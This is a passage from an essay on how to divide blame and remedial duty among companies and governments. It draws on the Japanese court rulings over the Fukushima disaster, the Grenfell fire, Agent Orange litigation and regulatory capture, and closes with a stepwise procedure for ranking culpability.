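The court therefore thought the plant would probably have flooded even with the wall. The Sendai High Court had presumed the opposite in 2020, because the state had not shown that the accident was unavoidable. So much of the disagreement was about which side should lose when nobody can be sure what would have happened.

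Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that a seawall and waterproofing of the plant's main facilities could together have averted the accident, and that the state should have ordered such measures even if a large tsunami was extremely unlikely (Stars and Stripes, 2022). Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who sided with the majority, replied that nobody seems to have seriously proposed waterproofing as well as a seawall before the accident. Miura's position is stronger if one thinks regulators should plan for their first line of defence to fail, especially at a nuclear plant.

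Justice Koichi Kusano, also in the majority, considered whether the smaller tsunami in the estimate would itself have caused a similar accident. If so, the state should perhaps not escape liability because a larger one came instead. Kusano concluded that it probably wouldn't have, but this was partly because of two conditions at the plant that day that officials who ignored the warning could not have counted on. Reactor 3 was getting outside power through reactor 2 during construction work, and reactor 4 was shut down for inspection.

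Later courts have followed the Supreme Court. Claims Journal's *Tokyo Court Holds Only Operator Liable for Fukushima Disaster, Reduces Damages* (2023) describes one of several such rulings. In August 2026, 176 evacuees in Sapporo dropped their claims against the state and settled with TEPCO, which apologised to them, according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). Two weeks later, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some of another 221 evacuees about 90 million yen in total, of the 2.9 billion the group had sought. The court again rejected the claim against the state, 张 (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports another award against TEPCO that October, when more than 22,000 people were still living as evacuees.

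Japan's nuclear compensation law makes a plant's operator pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, while victims who sue the state must show that it acted unlawfully and that this caused their losses. These rulings therefore do not establish that TEPCO was guilty and the state was not. If the majority was right that a seawall would have failed, it would also have failed if TEPCO had built it voluntarily, so the court's reasoning on causation does not distinguish the two morally.

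The majority did not find that the state had behaved well. Kanno wrote that it was hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to examine the warning and consider defences. If that is right, both may be culpable for leaving people in danger, even if neither could have protected them from this particular tsunami.

Courts have also disagreed about TEPCO's managers. In July 2022, a Tokyo court held four former executives liable to the company for failing to act. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports the court's view that waterproofing could have prevented the accident, a view the Supreme Court had declined to accept a month earlier. A higher court later overturned the ruling, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. TEPCO has to pay the evacuees whether or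 not its former executives are liable.

### Who should repair the harm?

An agent can have a duty to remedy a harm without being culpable for it, so deciding who is guilty doesn't settle who should help. Williams proposes three grounds for this duty: role, participation and capacity. In Williams's example of a burning building, a firefighter should go in first, then whoever helped cause the fire, then the strongest person in the crowd.

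When an injustice needs a remedy, the state usually has the first responsibility to provide it, since protecting people is part of its role. A company comes next if it took part in the injustice, and much later if it didn't. Williams therefore ranks companies high among those responsible for remedying the exploitation of workers, but well below other bodies when a population is starving, unless the companies helped cause the starvation.

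Williams puts capacity last because it can be unfair. Judging by capacity would single out someone who had saved carefully over someone who had wasted their money, even if the second person had caused the harm. It also ignores other claims on an agent's resources, such as the wages a company owes its staff.

Williams distinguishes four kinds of participant. Perpetrators cause harm intentionally, collaborators deliberately help them, bystanders could stop the harm but don't, and beneficiaries gain from it. None of these categories obviously fits the organisations involved in the Grenfell fire, since even the manufacturers that lied about their products did not intend anyone to be hurt. Williams counts negligent and risky conduct by companies as participation, so the list should include a category for agents that create a danger knowingly or carelessly. The housing ministry resembles a bystander,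 except that it had an official duty to prevent fires.

The ranking is hardest to apply when the guiltiest party can't pay. Williams imagines that a woman in a wheelchair started the fire. She can't carry anyone out, but she can phone the fire station or organise the rescuers. Williams infers that participation is enough to create a duty, because everyone can contribute something. That is true, but other people still have to carry the victims out. Similarly, a bankrupt water company can hand over its test records and any remaining money, but somebody else still has to pay for the victims' treatment.

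Whoever should act first need not be the one who finally bears the cost. The government should bring in clean water at once, because that is its role and it is able to, and then recover what it can from the company. If that isn't enough, former shareholders who received dividends from the savings have a moral reason to give some of the money back, even if they knew nothing and limited liability protects them in court. Taxpayers should pay the rest, since otherwise the victims would have to.

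Japanese law required nuclear operators to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover for each site, but compensation after the Fukushima disaster cost many times more. By 2022, the state had given TEPCO, the plant's operator, about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance, which TEPCO and other nuclear operators are supposed to repay gradually.

Kanno thought the state should bear the greatest share of responsibility for relief, whether or not it was negligent, because it had promoted nuclear power as national policy and set the standards for it, and because the public had used the electricity. Under Williams's scheme, that makes the state a participant and the public beneficiaries. But if taxpayers always bear the cost, operators have less reason to spend money on safety, so the state should still make TEPCO repay as much as it can.

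### Captured regulators and pressured firms

Firms sometimes influence the rules that others later judge them by. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries typically acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a weaker safety rule saves five manufacturers $10 million each and costs ten million residents $20 each, the residents lose four times as much as the manufacturers gain. But each manufacturer has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while few residents will write a letter over $20. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control.

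The certifiers in the Grenfell case had a particularly direct reason to please manufacturers, who paid them for tests and certificates. The International Bar Association reports that Moore-Bick thought the certifiers cared more about keeping these customers than holding them to account. Grenfell United, a group of survivors and bereaved families, blamed "corporate lobbying" for weak building control and the spread of dangerous products, according to PBC Today (2024). But capture can't be the whole explanation, because ministers also wanted less regulation for their own political reasons.

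In Japan, the ministry that promoted nuclear power also housed the agency responsible for its safety. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Regulatory capture generally makes the firm more culpable without making the regulator less so. A firm that weakens a safety rule and then harms people wrongs them twice, and it can't use Friedman's division of labour to excuse the harm. The regulator gave in to persuasion or convenience, and neither is an excuse. A junior inspector with no budget for independent tests may have an excuse, but then the ministers who refused the money are culpable.

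Governments can also push firms into doing harm. During the Vietnam War, the United States used the Defense Production Act to make chemical companies supply Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with the poison dioxin. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of the companies then asked the government to reimburse them, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that it did not have to, so the government contributed nothing to the settlement.

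An order backed by criminal penalties can excuse a company for making a product, but not for hiding what it knows about the danger, unless the government also ordered it to keep quiet. The manufacturers' guilt depends less on the order than on how much they told the government about dioxin, which was one of the main points in dispute.

Pressure to cut costs excuses a firm less than an order does. The tenant management organisation at Grenfell wanted to save money, and replacing the planned zinc cladding with aluminium panels saved about £293,000. The organisation is therefore partly responsible for the choice of a cheaper material. But it had not asked for a dangerous one. The architects and contractors could have recommended the version of the panels that Arconic sold with a fire-retardant core, or warned the organisation that the cheaper panels were unsafe.

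### A procedure for dividing blame

The following steps keep blame separate from compensation:

1. Establish what each party did, and what it knew or could have found out at the time.
2. Judge each party as if the others had done nothing wrong.
3. Reduce a party's guilt only if another deceived it, forced it to act, or gave it good reason to think there was no danger.
4. Ask which harms each party's wrong contributed to.
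5. Compare how guilty the parties are, considering their knowledge, their power to prevent the harm and any special duties to the victims. The result should be a ranking, not a set of percentages.
6. Decide separately who should repair the harm.

At Fukushima, TEPCO had the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate from 2008. The state had its own committee's warning from 2002 and could have ordered TEPCO to produce an estimate much earlier. Judged separately, each seems to have done wrong by letting years pass. The scientific disagreement about the warning, which TEPCO can cite in its defence, was a reason to settle the question quickly or to take cheaper precautions while the study continued.

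The third step reduces the state's blame somewhat. TEPCO did not give the safety agency its 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. This partly excuses the agency's inaction after 2008, but not its failure to demand an estimate in the six years before. The state's inaction gives TEPCO no similar excuse, because TEPCO knew more about the danger than the state.

The same uncertainty applies to both at the fourth step. If a seawall was the only realistic precaution, their delay may have made no difference to the accident. But if they should also have waterproofed the plant, as Miura thought, both contributed to it.

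The state had authority over the people living near the plant and so had a special duty to protect them, which adds to its blame. But TEPCO knew more, controlled the plant and could have acted without waiting for an order, so it was probably more to blame than the state. That ranking could reverse if officials turned out to have secretly seen the estimate in 2008 and told TEPCO to do nothing.
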